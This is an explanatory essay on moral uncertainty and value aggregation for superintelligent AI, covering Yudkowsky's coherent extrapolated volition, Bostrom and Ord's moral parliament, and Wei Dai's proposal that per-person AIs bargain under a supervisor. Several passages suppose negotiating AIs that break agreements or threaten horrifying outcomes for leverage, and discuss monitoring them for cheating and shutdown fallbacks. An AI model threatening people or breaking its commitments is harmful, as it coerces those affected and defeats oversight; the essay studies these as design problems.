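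Yudkowsky's account of moral words brings moral uncertainty closer to spread. If the right answer for Ines is whatever she would want after extrapolation, her doubts about total utilitarianism are doubts about where her own thinking would lead. But if her thinking could lead either way, which is a case of spread, there may be no single answer for her to find. In 2012 he suggested that a parliament could handle this kind of spread. Someone who believes that moral truth is independent of human minds would reject this account and say that all the possible versions of Ines might be wrong.

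Yudkowsky allowed that there might be a moral argument that every open-minded person would have to accept. He expected the extrapolation to find it if it existed, but he thought this unlikely.

### Do the reasons for caution amount to a rule?

The 2004 document gives no formula for acting when the spread is wide or when people still disagree after extrapolation, but it does give reasons for requiring coherence. The AI's task is to find out what humanity wants, and Yudkowsky accepted that humanity may not want anything in the relevant sense. If programmers forced the volitions into agreement, the AI would no longer be finding out what humanity wants.

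He also expected more agreement than present politics suggests. In his view, the wishes of Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis cancel out, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who love everyone, add up. Some conflicts come from factual mistakes that better knowledge would remove, and others from poor reasoning or impulses that people would prefer not to have.

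He made it easier to block an action than to start one because extrapolation is unreliable. If distant future selves predict that we will regret something, it is sensible to stop even if we don't understand why. It is much riskier to pursue a specific goal we don't understand just because they favour it.

Together these reasons suggest a policy of acting only on wide agreement and otherwise waiting. The AI would not create the trillion settlers if 40% of people strongly opposed it, or if people's extrapolated wishes could still turn out for or against it. But this policy gives a clear answer only if the AI is proposing to act and doing nothing leaves everything as it was.

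Suppose some of the 60% start to build the settlement themselves. In Yudkowsky's cheesecake example, the AI stops people from destroying cheesecakes, which shows that saying no can mean interfering with people. Here, the AI could prevent the settlers' creation because the 40% find it terrible, or prevent the 40% from sabotaging the project because the other side finds that terrible. Both are prevention, so making prevention easier doesn't settle which to choose. And if the region will soon be out of reach, the AI can't keep the options open, because waiting has the same result as refusing.

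The outcome could also depend on how strongly people feel. If 60% of people mildly favour the settlement and 10% strongly oppose it, one might multiply each percentage by the strength of the preference and compare the totals. The majority wins by 60 to 50 if the strong preference is five times as strong as the mild one, but loses by 70 to 60 if it is seven times as strong. Yudkowsky gave no method for comparing how strongly different people feel. This problem is similar to that of comparing stakes across moral theories.

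Yudkowsky's best answer to these objections is that the AI need not decide such questions. He guessed that people would want it to provide "emergency first aid" to civilisation and leave the rest of humanity's work to humanity. That would require only a few measures on which nearly all the possible volitions agree, such as preventing extinction. This greatly reduces the number of cases in which a rule is missing, but some remain, because an AI that could easily stop the settlement and chooses not to has still affected whether the settlers will exist.

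Yudkowsky did not treat his rules on coherence as final. Two days after writing the essay, he decided that he had confused two purposes. CEV might be a pleasant arrangement for people to live under, which he called a "Nice Place to Live", or a procedure for finding out what arrangement they want. He now thought the rules about coherence and influence belonged to the first purpose. In a starting procedure, they could make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. If an improvement was large enough, it might have to be possible to rewrite the procedure without any political compromise.

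LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost immediately. This goes further than the 2004 text, in which he called the essay obsolete but kept CEV as the initial procedure, adding that he might scrap it in 2005.

The change weakened the protection that strong minorities seemed to have. Elsewhere in the document, Yudkowsky considered that 80% of people might remain selfish even after extrapolation. They might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, or to exclude the other 20% from all further decisions. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to rule it out by writing a list of inalienable rights into the AI. He expected to get at least three of any ten rights wrong, and he thought that programmers who imposed their own list would be taking over the world.

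Yudkowsky's safeguards dealt mainly with when to give up. If people's wishes didn't cohere, the AI could extrapolate them further, then try the steps of the calculation in one other order. If that failed too, it should stop. The programmers could abandon an unsatisfactory design and try another definition of what humanity wants, but he would allow them about three attempts, because if they tried sixteen they would in effect be picking the future they liked. He also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. These safeguards could stop the AI from acting on a bad answer, but they didn't specify how to divide a future between people who wanted incompatible things.

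### The later restatement

The Arbital article reduces the improvements to three: more knowledge, fuller consideration of arguments, and greater self-knowledge and self-control. It describes CEV as an ideal for people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals, and recommends against it for the first advanced AI. That AI should instead perform a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and people could agree in advance to try CEV afterwards.

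Arbital treats incoherence as a less serious problem. Nearly everyone would want an AI to stop them from being turned into paperclips, but their wishes about pizza toppings would vary. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their toppings. If people's extrapolated wishes didn't agree even about the paperclips, the AI's designers should suspect that they had defined volition badly.

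Another rule covers small conflicts. If two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind, the rule is to bring one that both like. If there isn't one, the rule is to find a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, and "flip a coin or something" to decide who wins. A coin flip is fair enough when little is at stake, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a trillion people should exist.

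For more serious conflicts, the article refers to Bostrom's parliament. A minority that cares intensely about animals could spend most of its limited influence on protecting them, and should succeed because most people would gain little from harming animals. In case a selfish majority cared just as intensely, the article proposes giving a veto to the people who contributed to the project. Their extrapolated volition would vote yes or no on the result for all humanity. If it voted no, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out the parts of their decision-making that would disregard other people if given unchecked power. If the second vote was also no, the AI would shut down.

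In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection by Thomas Cederborg to the parliament as Bostrom had described it. The lottery assumption gives each group a chance of dictating the outcome if nobody makes a deal. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad for the others as their preferred future would be good. Without a deal, the others expect

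0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

They would be better off accepting nothing at all, so the 1% could demand the entire future in return for not creating the hell. Bostrom and Ord's ban on blackmail wouldn't obviously help, because these people aren't making a threat in order to bargain. Yudkowsky concluded that bargaining over humanity's future should not start from such a lottery.

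## Bargaining against expected utility when one's own values are uncertain

In the comments on Bostrom's 2009 post, Robin Hanson wanted to handle moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, by maximising expected utility. Bostrom replied that many ethical theories don't fit that framework.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer who wrote often on LessWrong, looked for a case that Bostrom's reply wouldn't cover. In *Value Uncertainty and the Singleton Scenario*, which he posted there on 24 January 2010, he considered someone who is sure that she should judge actions by their consequences alone but doesn't know which utility function expresses her values. Dai called this value uncertainty. He saw it as a special case of moral uncertainty in which nothing obvious stops her from following Hanson's suggestion, so one could compare the two methods directly.

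### The singleton and the solar system

Dai's example concerns a singleton, a single agency that controls the future, such as a world government or a superintelligent AI. Bostrom had already discussed the idea in *What is a Singleton?* (2006). Dai asked whether people who think a singleton is unlikely but potentially very valuable should still devote most of their effort to it.

The person in the example is an egoist who cares little about what others do with their resources. Dai measured resources in bits of negentropy, a physical quantity that limits how much useful work or computation a system can provide. He put the universe's negentropy at 10¹²⁰ bits and the solar system's at 10⁷⁷.

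There is a 1% chance of a singleton. If one arises, her prospects are as good as a one-in-five-billion chance of controlling the entire universe. If none arises, she gets a five-billionth of the solar system, and other beings take over the rest of the universe. She can work on one of two projects:

- **The singleton project** (Dai's project A) raises the chance of a singleton from 1% to 1.001%.
- **The wealth project** (project B) makes her share of the solar system a million times larger if there is no singleton.

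She has 99% credence that her utility grows with the logarithm of her resources, so every doubling is worth the same to her. She gives the other 1% to the view that it grows with their square root, so four times the resources are twice as good. Dai chose the numbers to favour the wealth project.

With natural logarithms, a millionfold increase in wealth adds about 13.8 units of utility on the logarithmic view. The increase has a 99% chance of mattering, so the wealth project gains her 13.7 units. The singleton project does slight harm on this view, because it moves a probability of 0.00001 from a future in which she has 2 × 10⁶⁷ bits, worth about 155 units, to one in which she almost certainly has nothing, which I count as zero utility.

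On the square-root view, the whole universe is worth 10⁶⁰ units and a one-in-five-billion chance of it is worth 2 × 10⁵⁰. An extra 0.00001 probability of getting that chance is therefore worth 2 × 10⁴⁵.

| | Gain on the logarithmic view (99%) | Gain on the square-root view (1%) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton project | −0.0015 | 2 × 10⁴⁵ | 2 × 10⁴³ |
| Wealth project | 13.7 | 4.4 × 10³⁶ | 4.4 × 10³⁴ |

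If she maximises expected utility, she should work on the singleton project. In Bostrom and Ord's parliament, 99 delegates vote for the wealth project and one votes against it. Dai thought the details of the negotiation hardly mattered when one side had such an advantage. He found both methods intuitively attractive and didn't know which to prefer. He also noted that Hanson's method had led to a conclusion Hanson rejected, since Hanson thought people paid too much attention to singletons.

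Dai's own figures don't support his claim that the singleton project would still come out ahead if its chance of success were 10⁻³⁰ instead of 0.00001. Its gain on the square-root view would then be 2 × 10²⁰, far less than the wealth project's 4.4 × 10³⁶, so both views would favour wealth. For the singleton project to come out ahead, its chance of success has to be at least about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. But Dai was right that her credence in the square-root view could be much lower than 1%, since anything above about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁵ is enough.

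That makes the calculation a case of fanaticism, and it makes the conclusion hard to escape by arguing about the credences. One commenter thought an egoist should choose between a logarithm and something that grows even more slowly, and that Dai had given the square root too much weight. This may well be true, but few people could claim to be sure enough of their own psychology to put the chance of error below one in 10⁴⁴.

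Tim Tyler objected to the scenario itself. He found it strange to suppose that a singleton might hand the universe to one person, since governments don't choose citizens at random and devote the country's resources to their wishes. Dai answered that the random draw was a minimum, since a singleton that couldn't work out how to merge everyone's values could always fall back on it, and could probably do better by sharing resources equally. An equal share of the universe is 2 × 10¹¹⁰ bits, which is about 70,000 times as good as the draw on the square-root view. On the logarithmic view, equal sharing turns the singleton project's small loss into a gain of 0.001, still much less than the 13.7 from wealth, so the two methods would still lead to different choices.

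### How the scale decides the result

The weighted sum adds logarithms to square roots as if both were in the same unit, and Dai gave no reason for this. If she multiplies the square-root function by 10⁻⁵⁰, it still describes the same preferences, but the singleton project's weighted gain on that view falls from 2 × 10⁴³ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, so by the weighted sum she should then work on wealth.

She could make the same change just by measuring resources in a different unit, so her choice of career would depend on the unit she used. If she counts negentropy in units of 10¹⁰⁰ bits, every square root shrinks by a factor of 10⁵⁰. The logarithms all fall by the same constant, about 230, so the logarithmic gain from each project stays the same.

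One commenter pointed out at the time that it wasn't clear which rescalings of the two functions should count. The commenter added that if what matters is the fraction of achievable utility she gets, the square-root function shrinks more than the logarithmic one. The table compares four ways of matching the scales.

| Matching rule | Weighted gain, singleton project | Weighted gain, wealth project |
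|---|---|---|
| Both functions applied to bits, as in Dai's example | 2 × 10⁴³ | 4.4 × 10³⁴ |
| Square-root function multiplied by 10⁻⁵⁰ | −0.0015 | 13.5 |
| On both views, having nothing is worth 0 and the universe 1 | −0.000006 | 0.05 |
| On both views, one more bit is worth the same to someone with a five-billionth of the solar system | 9 × 10⁹ | 33 |

The last two rules are both reasonable, but they lead to opposite choices. The commenter's rule doesn't make the decision more balanced either. Under it, she should choose wealth unless her credence in the logarithmic view is below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the logarithmic view now dominates almost regardless of its probability. LessWrong contributors returned to such normalisation rules in 2014.

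Value uncertainty is therefore harder for Hanson's method than Dai supposed. Both of the agent's possible utility functions fit the expected utility framework, but she still needs an intertheoretic comparison before she can add them.

Another commenter offered a simpler version of the problem. Someone is 99.9% sure that an action has a utility of 0 by her values and thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it has a utility of 1,000,000. The alternative certainly has a utility of 1. The risky action has an expected utility of 1,000, and the commenter thought it would look silly not to treat this as an ordinary calculation. Dai replied that he wasn't exactly horrified by the result but didn't find it quite intuitive either, especially with more extreme numbers. The simple version is persuasive largely because it puts every number on one scale from the start, the step that needs defending in Dai's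 example.

### Ord's reply

Toby Ord said in the thread that Dai had drawn the contrast with Hanson wrongly. He said that he and Bostrom had always been tempted to treat moral and factual uncertainty the same way as far as possible. They looked for other methods because some comparisons seem undefined, such as how much happiness for a utilitarian is worth a broken promise for a Kantian. In Dai's case, they "would simply multiply it out". Ord saw bargaining, voting and markets as ways to get the hard cases mostly right instead of having nothing to say about them, not as a plausible route to a uniquely correct answer.

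This gives the parliament a smaller role than a reader of the 2009 post might have expected, as a fallback for cases in which expected utility is unavailable. But Dai's example may be one of those cases. Bostrom had used total and average utilitarianism to show that even two consequentialist theories are hard to combine, and the missing scale in Dai's example is the same problem.

Ord treated the example differently because he thought negentropy was unlikely to be good in itself, and that what matters is what one does with it. He compared it to money. If someone doesn't know what additional money would be worth to her, any plausible theory treats this as uncertainty about facts.

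On that interpretation, the facts may supply the scale. If utility means the amount of happiness that resources would bring her, the logarithmic and square-root views are rival predictions about a single quantity, and a complete version of each has to include how much happiness a given amount of resources produces. She can weight these predictions by their probabilities in the usual way. But if a utility function only represents her preferences, there is no such quantity to predict, and she has no way to fix the scale. Dai's answer to Ord suggests that he had something closer to this second case in mind. He wrote that what he would do with negentropy depended largely on what he valued, which he didn't know yet.

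Dai also asked why Ord preferred to multiply. Ord replied that whenever people could maximise expected value but don't, one can normally find cases in which their behaviour looks mistaken. For instance, they might be open to "value-pumping", in which a person accepts a series of exchanges that each look like an improvement but ends up worse off than at the start.

Dai doubted that this could happen to a bargaining solution, since the delegates would foresee it and choose something else. Whether he was right depends on what they bargain about. If they vote on one pair of options at a time, their collective preferences can form a cycle, as Newberry and Ord later showed, and someone could charge them a small fee for each exchange around it. Delegates who agree on a complete policy in advance can avoid this, but only if they can foresee every exchange.

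He then turned the argument against Ord. If the danger of value-pumping is a reason to reject bargaining here, it seems an equally good reason to reject it for moral uncertainty in general. One would then maximise expected utility throughout and discard any moral philosophy that doesn't fit. Ord's appeal to undefined comparisons only partly answers this, because it explains why a person can't always maximise expected utility but doesn't make bargaining any safer from value-pumping.

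### What one vote in a hundred can buy

Ord also denied that his and Bostrom's parliament would decide the case as Dai had described. Simple majority rule doesn't work, he wrote, because with only two theories it means following the more probable one. He would prefer a "random dictator", which means actually holding the lottery among the theories. Dai's egoist would then have a 1% chance of working on the singleton project. Alternatively, the delegates could bargain over future decisions too, or over all conceivable ones. The square-root delegate could then offer to give way in most later votes to win this one.

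Dai answered that he had assumed there would be no later decisions, and he thought the procedure in Bostrom's post would then pick the wealth project with certainty. This seems right, at least for a single vote between two options. The lottery assumption changes what delegates are willing to trade, but here the single delegate has nothing to offer.

Allowing later decisions helps her a good deal, though perhaps not enough. She needs 50 more votes for the singleton project to win by 51 to 49. The other delegates believe that each vote they give her lowers the chance of the wealth project by one percentage point, so they expect to lose half of 13.7 units, or about 6.8, by giving her 50. In return she can offer only her one vote in each later decision, which they value at a hundredth of what is at stake in that decision. They should therefore accept if the later decisions are together worth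 about fifty times as much to them as this one, which is conceivable over a lifetime.

But the lower a view's credence, the more it has to concede to get its way. Dai pointed out that a square-root view with a credence of 10⁻¹⁰ would have very little chance of offering enough concessions, while the expected-utility calculation would still favour the singleton project. By the same arithmetic, the later decisions would have to be worth about five billion times as much as this one. Bargaining and expected utility give different results in the long run, and the difference is greatest when a very improbable view attaches enormous importance to a choice.

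One commenter compared the difference between bargaining and expected utility to that between a median and a mean. The mean of a set of measurements takes account of every value, including probable errors, so a single wild reading can ruin it. The median is more robust but doesn't reflect how far away the extreme values are. The commenter tentatively favoured the robust method for people unsure of their own values. The comparison fits a single vote very well, but it fits a parliament with many decisions less well, because a minority that cares intensely about one decision can trade its votes on the others to win it.

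In his first answer to Ord, Dai wrote that he might favor bargaining more than Ord and Bostrom did. He thought that bargaining theory, or some improvement on it, could provide the canonical way to merge values, even if not whole moral philosophies. He was also thinking about how to merge the values of different people. Ord found bargaining useful mainly where he lacked a common scale.

### Would the delegates pay for moral inquiry?

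The most serious objection to bargaining in the thread came from a commenter who argued that a parliament places no value on information about which values are correct. Someone unsure of her values should want that information very much, and the commenter thought it worth vast resources.

The argument relies on a rule of probability that LessWrong's contributors called conservation of expected evidence. Someone's credence before she sees a piece of evidence must equal the average of the credences she might have afterwards, weighted by their probabilities. If she expected the evidence to make her more confident on average, she should be more confident already.

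Suppose she gives theory S a credence of 60% and theory T 40%. She can spend a year studying moral philosophy, which is equally likely to raise her credence in S to 80% or lower it to 40%, so her expected credence is still 60%. Afterwards she must choose between two acts. Under S, the first is worth 10 and the second 0. Under T, these values are reversed. For simplicity, assume that both theories use the same scale.

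If she doesn't study, she chooses the first act, with an expected utility of 6. If she studies and her credence in S rises to 80%, the first act has an expected utility of 8. If her credence falls to 40%, she switches to the second act and expects 6. The average is 7, so the year of study is worth 1 unit to her.

Under the lottery assumption, the delegates of S think that their act has a 60% chance of being chosen now, and that after the study it will have either an 80% or a 40% chance. They expect 6 units with or without the study, and the delegates of T expect 4, so the delegates see no benefit in it and would give up nothing for it. The commenter allowed that some quirk of the negotiation might lead them to vote for the study anyway, but not that they would give up much for it.

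Bargaining can make this worse. In the trade between utilitarianism and common-sense morality described earlier, with 40 and 60 delegates, each side gives way on the issue that matters less to it and gets 19 of a possible 20 units. If an inquiry that required no resources would reveal which theory is true, that theory's delegates would fill the parliament and get all 20 units, and the other side would get nothing. The utilitarians would expect 0.4 × 20 = 8 units from the inquiry, and the common-sense delegates 0.6 × 20 = 12. Both would prefer the 19 units from the trade, so they would vote unanimously against the inquiry and would even give up some units to prevent it, although the person they represent would gain 1 unit by learning the truth.

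One participant in the thread suggested addressing the problem by having each delegate predict the results of future inquiry as if her own theory were true. Another worried that this would decide the conclusion in advance. The first replied that it would do so only if delegates could claim any result as support. Delegates would still have to make definite predictions and accept the outcome, but each would use her own predictions instead of the undecided person's.

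On the original figures in the example of the year's study, the chance that her credence in S will rise to 80% is two-thirds if S is true and one quarter if T is true. The delegates of S therefore expect to have 67 of 100 seats instead of 60, while the delegates of T expect 50 instead of 40. These expectations add up to more than 100 seats, so they can't both be right, but both groups now want the study.

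This doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. If a theory is true, relevant evidence will on average raise one's credence in it, and irrelevant evidence will leave it unchanged. The repair also works in the trade example. Each side now expects a conclusive inquiry to prove it right and give it 20 units instead of 19. Each would therefore give up to 1 unit for the inquiry, which is exactly what the answer is worth to the person.

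The parliament doesn't always value the year's study correctly. The delegates of S expect the study to raise the chance of their act by 6.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.67 units to them. If everyone must give up 0.9 units for it, they will oppose it, although it is worth 1 unit to the person. The delegates of T, who value it at 1 unit, would have to win their support with concessions elsewhere.

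The repair also requires each theory's delegates to know what evidence to expect if their theory is true. That is reasonable for some kinds of value uncertainty. If Dai's egoist has square-root preferences, she can expect to find herself taking large risks for large gains. It is much less clear what someone would observe if total utilitarianism were true and average utilitarianism false. The total utilitarian delegates might predict that careful reflection will tend to favour their theory, but this assumes that reflection tends to lead people towards the moral truth. Delegates of a theory on which moral reflection is corrupting would not assume this, and would keep voting against the study.

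## Bargaining as a way to combine many people's values in one AI

In LessWrong's open thread for January 2010, a page for short comments on any subject, Dai asked how to program an AI to represent the interests of a group. His egoist's competing utility functions had all belonged to one person, whereas in a group each belongs to a different person, and the AI's actions affect all of them.

### The trouble with averaging

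Dai described the standard utilitarian solution as giving the AI the average of the group members' utility functions. Suppose the group consists of Mara and Theo, who must settle what happens on Earth and what happens in the rest of space. Each would like to decide both, but Mara cares more about Earth and Theo more about space.

| Outcome | Mara | Theo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara decides both | 100 | 0 | 50 |
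| Theo decides both | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Mara decides about Earth, Theo about space | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Theo decides about Earth, Mara about space | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The average of their utilities is highest when Mara gets Earth and Theo gets space. Multiplying all of Theo's utilities by 1,000 leaves his preferences the same, but the average is then highest when he decides both, at 50,000 compared with 40,040 for the split. The same difficulty arose for one person unsure between total and average utilitarianism.

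The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known defence of averaging in 1955, when he derived a weighted sum of people's utilities from the assumptions of expected utility theory. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, restates the usual criticism that nobody can separate a person's weight in this sum from their utilities, because doubling someone's utilities and halving their weight leaves every decision unchanged. Mononen shows that one can often identify both, but only by departing from expected utility.

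In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Johannes Treutlein mentions another drawback of adding utilities. Depending on how the utilities are scaled, the result may leave somebody worse off than if the group had reached no agreement.

### One AI for each person

Dai proposed building one AI for each member of the group and giving it that member's utility function. At a fixed time, a random draw would select one of the AIs to take over the universe. Until then, the AIs would negotiate, with help enforcing their agreements if needed.

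If the negotiations fail, the draw decides the outcome, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. Mara and Theo each have an equal chance of getting everything or nothing, so each expects 50 units. If their AIs agree that Mara's wishes will govern Earth and Theo's will govern space, each gets 80 instead. It then no longer matters which AI the draw selects, because either would carry out the same agreement.

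Multiplying Theo's utilities by 1,000 now changes nothing, because the AIs can bargain without comparing his units with Mara's. Theo also couldn't end up deciding everything, because that outcome has a utility of 0 for Mara and her AI would prefer the lottery.

Dai argued that AIs would have to know how to negotiate with one another anyway, so designers could base the scheme on that ability "for free". He also saw little question that the scheme was fair, because everyone had equal bargaining power.

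The agreement needs enforcing because, if the draw selects Theo's AI, it could break its promise and get 100 units for Theo instead of 80. One commenter suggested giving the negotiators no physical powers and having another AI monitor them for cheating. Dai answered that he had meant something like this, with a supervising process that governs the negotiation and finally releases one AI. The group would then have to trust the supervisor before it could trust any of the negotiators.

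Dai added a note that he had found "a very similar idea" in an earlier comment by Yudkowsky. Dai later quoted a phrase from that comment, which identifies it as Yudkowsky's reply to Bostrom's 2009 post. Yudkowsky was discussing how to set up the delegates in Bostrom and Ord's parliament and didn't propose an AI for each person, so the similar idea was the parliament itself.

Bostrom's and Dai's schemes are closely alike in that each party bargains for its own utility function, believing that a lottery could decide the outcome, and nobody compares one party's stakes with another's. But the lottery is real only in Dai's scheme, where the universe would be run according to one person's values if the AIs failed to agree.

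### How people differ from theories

If Ines became certain that average utilitarianism was false, she would be right to remove its delegates from her moral parliament, and this would wrong nobody. Theo's share doesn't depend on the chance that he is right, and he would have a claim to it even if everyone else thought his tastes ridiculous. Losing a vote also doesn't hurt a theory, but it may mean that a person has to live in a world he hates.

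A procedure that works for combining moral theories may be unsuitable for combining people's values. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that three methods of normalising utility functions before adding them cause a problem when the functions belong to billions of people, but not when they belong to moral theories.

People also disagree about facts. The AI researcher Andrew Critch emphasised this in a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that a discussion of how AI will benefit humanity has to allow for different beliefs about what is beneficial. The delegates in one person's moral parliament would normally all use that person's factual beliefs. Mara and Theo may have different factual beliefs, which allows a kind of bargain that the parliament would not ordinarily produce.

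Suppose Mara is 90% sure that a new kind of spacecraft will work, and Theo is 90% sure that it won't. They could agree to let Mara decide everything if it works and Theo decide everything if it doesn't. Each expects 90 units, so both prefer this bet to the agreement worth 80, but one of them will end up with nothing. An AI that knew more about spacecraft than either of them would see that they can't both have a 90% chance of winning. Dai specified whose utility function each AI would have but didn't say whose beliefs it would use.

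### How a threat changes the agreement

In his reply to Bostrom, written no later than January 2010, Yudkowsky also identified the main danger for Dai's scheme. He thought the delegates must not negotiate quite like real agents, and in particular that none should "threaten to adopt an extremely negative policy" to gain leverage over the others.

The Nash bargaining solution is a standard rule for predicting which agreement the parties will reach, and so what such a threat can achieve. It maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Without threats, the agreement worth 80 to each gives each a gain of 30, for a product of 30 × 30 = 900. If Mara and Theo can divide control of Earth or of space in any proportion, no other agreement has a higher product.

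Now Theo's AI commits itself to a different plan in case the talks fail and the draw selects it. Instead of doing what Theo likes best, it will do something that Mara finds horrifying. This is worth −500 to her and 90 to Theo, so he would lose only 10 units by carrying out the threat. Without an agreement, Mara now expects

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−500) = −200,

and Theo expects 0.5 × 90 = 45.

If Mara gives up a share *e* of her control over Earth, she gets 80 − 80*e* and Theo gets 80 + 20*e*. The product of their gains is (280 − 80*e*)(35 + 20*e*), which is greatest when *e* is seven eighths.

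| | No agreement: Mara | No agreement: Theo | Agreement: Mara | Agreement: Theo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threats | 50 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Theo's AI threatens | −200 | 45 | 10 | 97.5 |
| Both threaten equally | −205 | −205 | 80 | 80 |

Theo gains 17.5 units from a threat he never has to carry out. Mara ends up with 10 units instead of the 50 she would have expected from the original lottery, so the scheme no longer guarantees that everyone does at least as well as in that lottery. If Mara's AI can make an equally serious threat, the two threats cancel out in the agreement, but a breakdown in the talks would be a disaster for both Theo and Mara.

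Another participant in the open thread had called "equal bargaining power" vague, because an AI's power might depend on its position and values as well as its chance in the draw. Dai connected this with Yudkowsky's comment, since someone whose values make her vulnerable to threats might have less bargaining power than others with the same chance of being selected. For example, Mara can't threaten Theo in return if nothing horrifies him.

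Bostrom's ban on blackmail may be enough for imaginary delegates, but Dai's AIs would actually negotiate, so their supervisor would need a way to recognise threats. In 2014, a contributor to the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* worried that a superintelligent AI's delegates would find other unexpected tactics. The contributor suggested replacing each delegate's intelligence with a fixed algorithm that determines which deals to accept.

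Yudkowsky also had a more general doubt about bargaining. He asked whether any form of negotiation matches the "right answer" exactly or is only an awkward tool for getting closer to it. Theo's threat makes this doubt easy to understand, because it changes the fate of most of Earth without giving any new information about what he values or how much he deserves.

### A floor under each utility function

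Dai offered a possible solution to the threat problem in the same thread. He suggested setting a lower bound on each delegate's utility function at the value of the original lottery, in which the selected AI follows its own person's values. Delegates would then count even an extremely negative outcome as no worse than the lottery, so threatening such an outcome would achieve nothing.

In the example, the floor is 50 for both people. Mara's AI counts the horrifying world as 50 instead of −500, and it also counts the world in which Theo simply gets his way as 50 instead of 0. With or without the threat, it therefore values the lottery at

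0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75.

The agreement is still worth 80 to each person, so the floor protects against this threat. But the floor also makes the AIs overvalue the lottery. If the best available agreement were worth 70 to each person, both people would gain 20 units by accepting it, but both AIs would refuse because they value the lottery at 75.

Applying the floor to the whole lottery instead of to each possible world avoids this side effect. Mara's AI would then value the lottery at 50, whatever Theo's AI threatened to do. Dai's short comment doesn't make clear which version he meant.

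Both versions discard information about how bad the worst outcomes are. If the floor applies to each world, Mara's AI treats a mild disappointment worth 49 and a catastrophe worth −500 as equally bad. It would therefore value an agreement with a 90% chance of 90 units and a 10% chance of −500 at 86 units, and prefer it to the safe agreement worth 80. The true expected value is 31, and Mara herself would prefer the original lottery.

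If the floor applies only to the lottery as a whole, Mara's AI can still judge agreements correctly. But it would reject an agreement worth 40 even if Theo's AI were certain to carry out its threat, which would leave her with an expected −200. The floor protects her only if Theo's AI realises that threats are useless and so doesn't make any.

Neither version deals well with people who sincerely want terrible things. In Cederborg's example, 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else. That hell is part of the original lottery, so the floor for the others is −0.01. If the floor applies to the whole lottery, it changes nothing, and the others would still be better off surrendering the entire future. If it applies to each world, hell counts as −0.01 instead of −100. The others' delegates would then have no reason to surrender, but they would hardly mind a 1% chance of hell.

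### False preferences and unequal power

The floor also depends on knowing what each person really wants. One commenter objected that members of the group could exaggerate their preferences when programming their AIs. Someone whose ideal amount of some good is 6 could program an AI to seek 12, then settle for 6 in exchange for concessions on something else.

Theo can gain from this without making any threats. He cares four times as much about space as about Earth, but suppose he programs his AI to value them equally, at 50 units each. By those values, an agreement that gives him only space is no better than the lottery, which is also worth 50. The Nash solution then requires Mara to give up three sixteenths of Earth. She gets 65 units, and Theo gets 83.75 by his true preferences instead of 80.

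If both pretend to value Earth and space equally, their AIs will rate giving Mara space and Theo Earth as highly as the agreement worth 80. That trade is really worth only 20 to each.

Reading people's utility functions directly from their brains would stop them from lying about what they want. But another commenter pointed out that people could then deliberately change their preferences. Theo might make himself care about Earth as much as about space, so that the AI finds this exaggerated preference in his brain. His future self may be less satisfied with the result, but his present self gets more of what he wants.

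Dai agreed that this was a problem. He had raised it himself in an earlier thread and had since learned that it was a standard concern in bargaining theory. He answered that somebody has to solve it anyway, because AIs will need to negotiate with one another. That doesn't help his scheme much unless a solution exists. The moral parliament largely avoids the problem, because theories in one person's head can't plan ahead and rewrite themselves.

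A commenter also objected that powerful people would never accept equal weights. They had worked hard for their position, the commenter wrote, and would ridicule and fight the scheme. Dai replied that his main idea was supervised bargaining, and that how much power each person should have was mostly a separate matter. If equal power proved impractical or immoral, the group could choose another distribution.

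The example suggests that powerful people might gain little by insisting on better odds. If the draw gives Mara a 70% chance instead of 50%, the Nash solution gives her 81.25 units instead of 80, and Theo gets 75. Her gain is small because the trade is already so good for both of them. But giving powerful people better odds weakens one of the two advantages Dai had claimed. He had called the scheme fair because everyone had equal bargaining power, so an unequal draw would need another defence.

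### Merging values without negotiation

Vladimir Nesov, another frequent writer on LessWrong, doubted that AIs with fixed values should settle the matter among themselves. He compared this to preserving human values by letting humanity go on as it is. A good method of finding out what someone wants shouldn't depend on how powerful she is. He thought a method of merging people's values could likewise work directly on the values and be fairer by ignoring bargaining power.

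One reader asked whether Nesov knew how to divide the pie when one AI wants only X, another wants only Y, and the amounts of X and Y must add up to 1. No neutral "best way" exists to resolve that conflict. Nesov answered that he wasn't claiming to have a neutral standard. He argued that designers who merge values directly have more options than AIs that must argue or fight, so the best result the designers could reach would be better by any given standard.

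This argument is nearly right. The best direct method can't be worse than negotiation, because it could copy the agreement the AIs would have reached, though it need not be better. But the argument assumes the designers already have a standard for judging the results. Dai's scheme was attractive because it seemed to need no standard beyond an equal chance for everyone. He conceded that negotiation was probably not the best method, but he thought it better than earlier proposals and a possible clue to the real solution.

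Dai then asked Nesov where the standard would come from. He called this a bootstrapping problem, because finding out exactly what humans value requires knowing how to combine different people's values, but the right way to combine them seems to depend on what humans value.

Asking people whether they prefer averaging or bargaining doesn't settle which to use, because each method can select itself. Suppose Theo's utilities are on a scale 1,000 times larger than Mara's. Averaging then lets him decide everything, whereas bargaining gives each of them the matter they care about more. If one uses averaging to choose between the two methods, averaging wins by 50,000 to 40,040. If Mara and Theo bargain over the choice, Mara rejects averaging because it would leave her with nothing, so they choose bargaining.

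Nesov agreed that using an existing preference to judge what should result from a merger would only return that same preference. He thought that how to combine two preferences fairly might be a better question, though he doubted its relevance too. For the time being, he was trying to work out what kind of mathematical object a preference is.

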